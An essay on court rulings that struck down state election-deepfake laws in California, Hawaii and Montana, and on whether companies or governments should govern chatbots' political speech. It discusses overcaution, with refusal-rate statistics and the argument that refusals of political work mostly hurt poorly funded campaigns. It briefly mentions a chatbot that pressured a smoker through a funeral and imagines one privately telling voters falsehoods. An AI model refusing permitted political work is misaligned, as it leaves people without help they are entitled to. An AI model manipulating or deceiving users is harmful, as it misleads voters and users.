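Christopher Kohls makes political parodies, including a fake ad that used AI to copy Kamala Harris's voice. A 2024 California law, AB 2839, banned realistic fakes of candidates saying or doing things they hadn't, if the fakes were reasonably likely to harm their reputations or electoral chances. The law required parody to carry a label and let anyone who received a banned fake sue. Kohls challenged it, along with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

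Judge John Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs in August 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he accepted that deepfakes put elections at risk and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But because the law restricted political speech based on its content, the state also had to show that no less restrictive method would work, and it did not.

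Mendez pointed out that California already had laws against defamation and invasion of privacy. It could also have banned only false statements about when and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had been harmed to sue. The law was also one-sided, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one.

Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might lose her some voters and win her others, so nobody could know in advance whether it was illegal. California's own lawyer took no position on whether the Harris parody broke the law. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required label was so large that it would often have filled the screen.

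To show that California had alternatives, he cited an expert who said that Grok and X's Community Notes were already checking facts on a large scale. Citing Grok was odd, because it had called itself MechaHitler seven weeks earlier.

Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have required social media platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He based that ruling on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, rather than on the First Amendment.

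Judge Shanlyn Park also struck down a Hawaii law in January 2026. From February until the general election in every election year, the law made it a crime to recklessly spread deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects. A disclaimer would have protected someone posting a video only if it stayed on screen throughout, in letters as large as any other text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Hawaii's lawyers conceded that less restrictive alternatives existed and argued only that they would be less effective. Park thought the state could answer false claims with true ones and teach voters to spot fakes, even if that cost more than a ban.

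Montana's law was a harder case because the fakes, a conservative group's mailers showing candidates holding pride flags, weren't obviously jokes. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law against the group, as reported in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). Her reasons included the law's exceptions for satire and parody. California lost partly because its law burdened satire, but the Montana ruling shows that a legislature can't fix such a law just by adding an exception.

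Even the narrower ban that Mendez suggested might not survive in court. Cox (2026) reports in *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons* that an appeals court limited Minnesota's efforts against election disinformation on First Amendment grounds, though the case didn't involve AI.

The California and Montana orders protect only the people who sued, and higher courts may disagree with them. But the rulings show that people who call deepfake bans censorship have a serious legal argument. The practical case for the bans is also weak, since deepfakes apparently had little influence in 2024.

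The California ruling is also a problem for people who see disclosure as the moderate option. Mendez noted that under existing precedent, even a pure transparency rule must pass the strictest test if it forces people to say something non-commercial. If a state required companies to publish their chatbots' instructions, it would probably argue that this is like listing the ingredients on a food packet. A company might reply that its instructions are more like a newspaper's editorial guidelines, and it isn't clear who would win.

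### Campaign limits and refusals

Some developers restrict what political campaigns can do with their models. OpenAI limits the use of its models for campaigning and lobbying, and Anthropic has trained Claude not to write political ads or propaganda. Each company decides for itself which uses fall under its restrictions.

The limits mostly hurt campaigns without much money. A school board candidate who can't afford a speechwriter loses more than a senator with a staff of twenty. The limits haven't kept AI out of politics either, since it appeared in ads for the 2026 midterms. They might do more to stop a campaign from holding millions of automated conversations with voters, but the campaign could switch to an open model.

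A chatbot that refuses whole topics comes closest to what Andreessen fears, because the user can't get an answer and may never learn why. Most of the companies that published or appeared in these tests have an incentive to refuse less, because OpenAI counts an unjustified political refusal as bias and Anthropic reports refusal rates. In Anthropic's test, its own models refused 3% and 5% of the time, Llama 4 refused 9%, and Grok 4 hardly ever refused.

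A chatbot can refuse to make a particular thing, such as a fake photograph of ballot stuffing, and still discuss election fraud as much as the user wants. But such safeguards are unreliable, and Ahmed reports that tests in October 2026 still found significant flaws in them.

### Who would judge manipulation?

The rulings support a broader argument against letting any official decide which AI influence is acceptable. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar quoted by Belanger, praised an earlier order by Mendez for recognising that government regulation is the wrong answer to deepfakes. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the Hawaii ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

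Vague rules deter people from speaking even when they would win in court. Suppose a cartoonist expects to earn $200 from a fake video of a governor and thinks there is a 1% chance that an angry viewer will sue her. If defending herself would cost $50,000, her expected legal cost is $500, more than she would earn, so she doesn't make the video.

"Manipulation" is an even vaguer category than "deceptive video". People can agree on every fact about the chatbot that used a funeral to make a smoker quit and still disagree about whether it manipulated him. A government office that settled such questions for every chatbot would decide which true arguments are too emotional for people to hear, and it would probably have to read private conversations. Its head could have more influence over public debate than any AI company has now, and that power would pass to the next government, which the office's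 supporters might not trust.

This is a very strong argument against a general ban on manipulative AI, but a weak one against testing a model or publishing its instructions.

### Leaving the choice to a few companies

If governments stay out, companies still decide how chatbots talk about politics. OpenAI wrote the standard of objectivity that it uses to judge ChatGPT, and Anthropic chose Claude's traits. Kohls sued California and won, and the court explained why in a 24-page decision. A user who thinks a chatbot is slanted can't bring the same First Amendment challenge against its maker, because the amendment restrains governments, not companies.

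The people who run and fund these companies also have political interests. Leading the Future is a political action committee backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and by Andreessen's firm. It reportedly spent $8 million in a congressional primary trying to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*, 2026). Brockman and the firm are entitled to spend their money this way, and there is no sign that ChatGPT treated Bores unfairly. But unless someone outside OpenAI tested ChatGPT, voters had to trust the company about that.

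A civil libertarian can reply that companies compete with each other and can't fine or imprison anyone. Those are good reasons to prefer several companies to a single government office, but they don't justify letting the companies keep their choices secret.

The judges prefer to answer bad speech with more speech, but that also depends on people knowing what was said. El-Sayed could respond to an ad shown across Michigan. If a chatbot told 50,000 voters something false about him in private conversations, he might never find out unless researchers regularly asked it about the candidates and published its answers.
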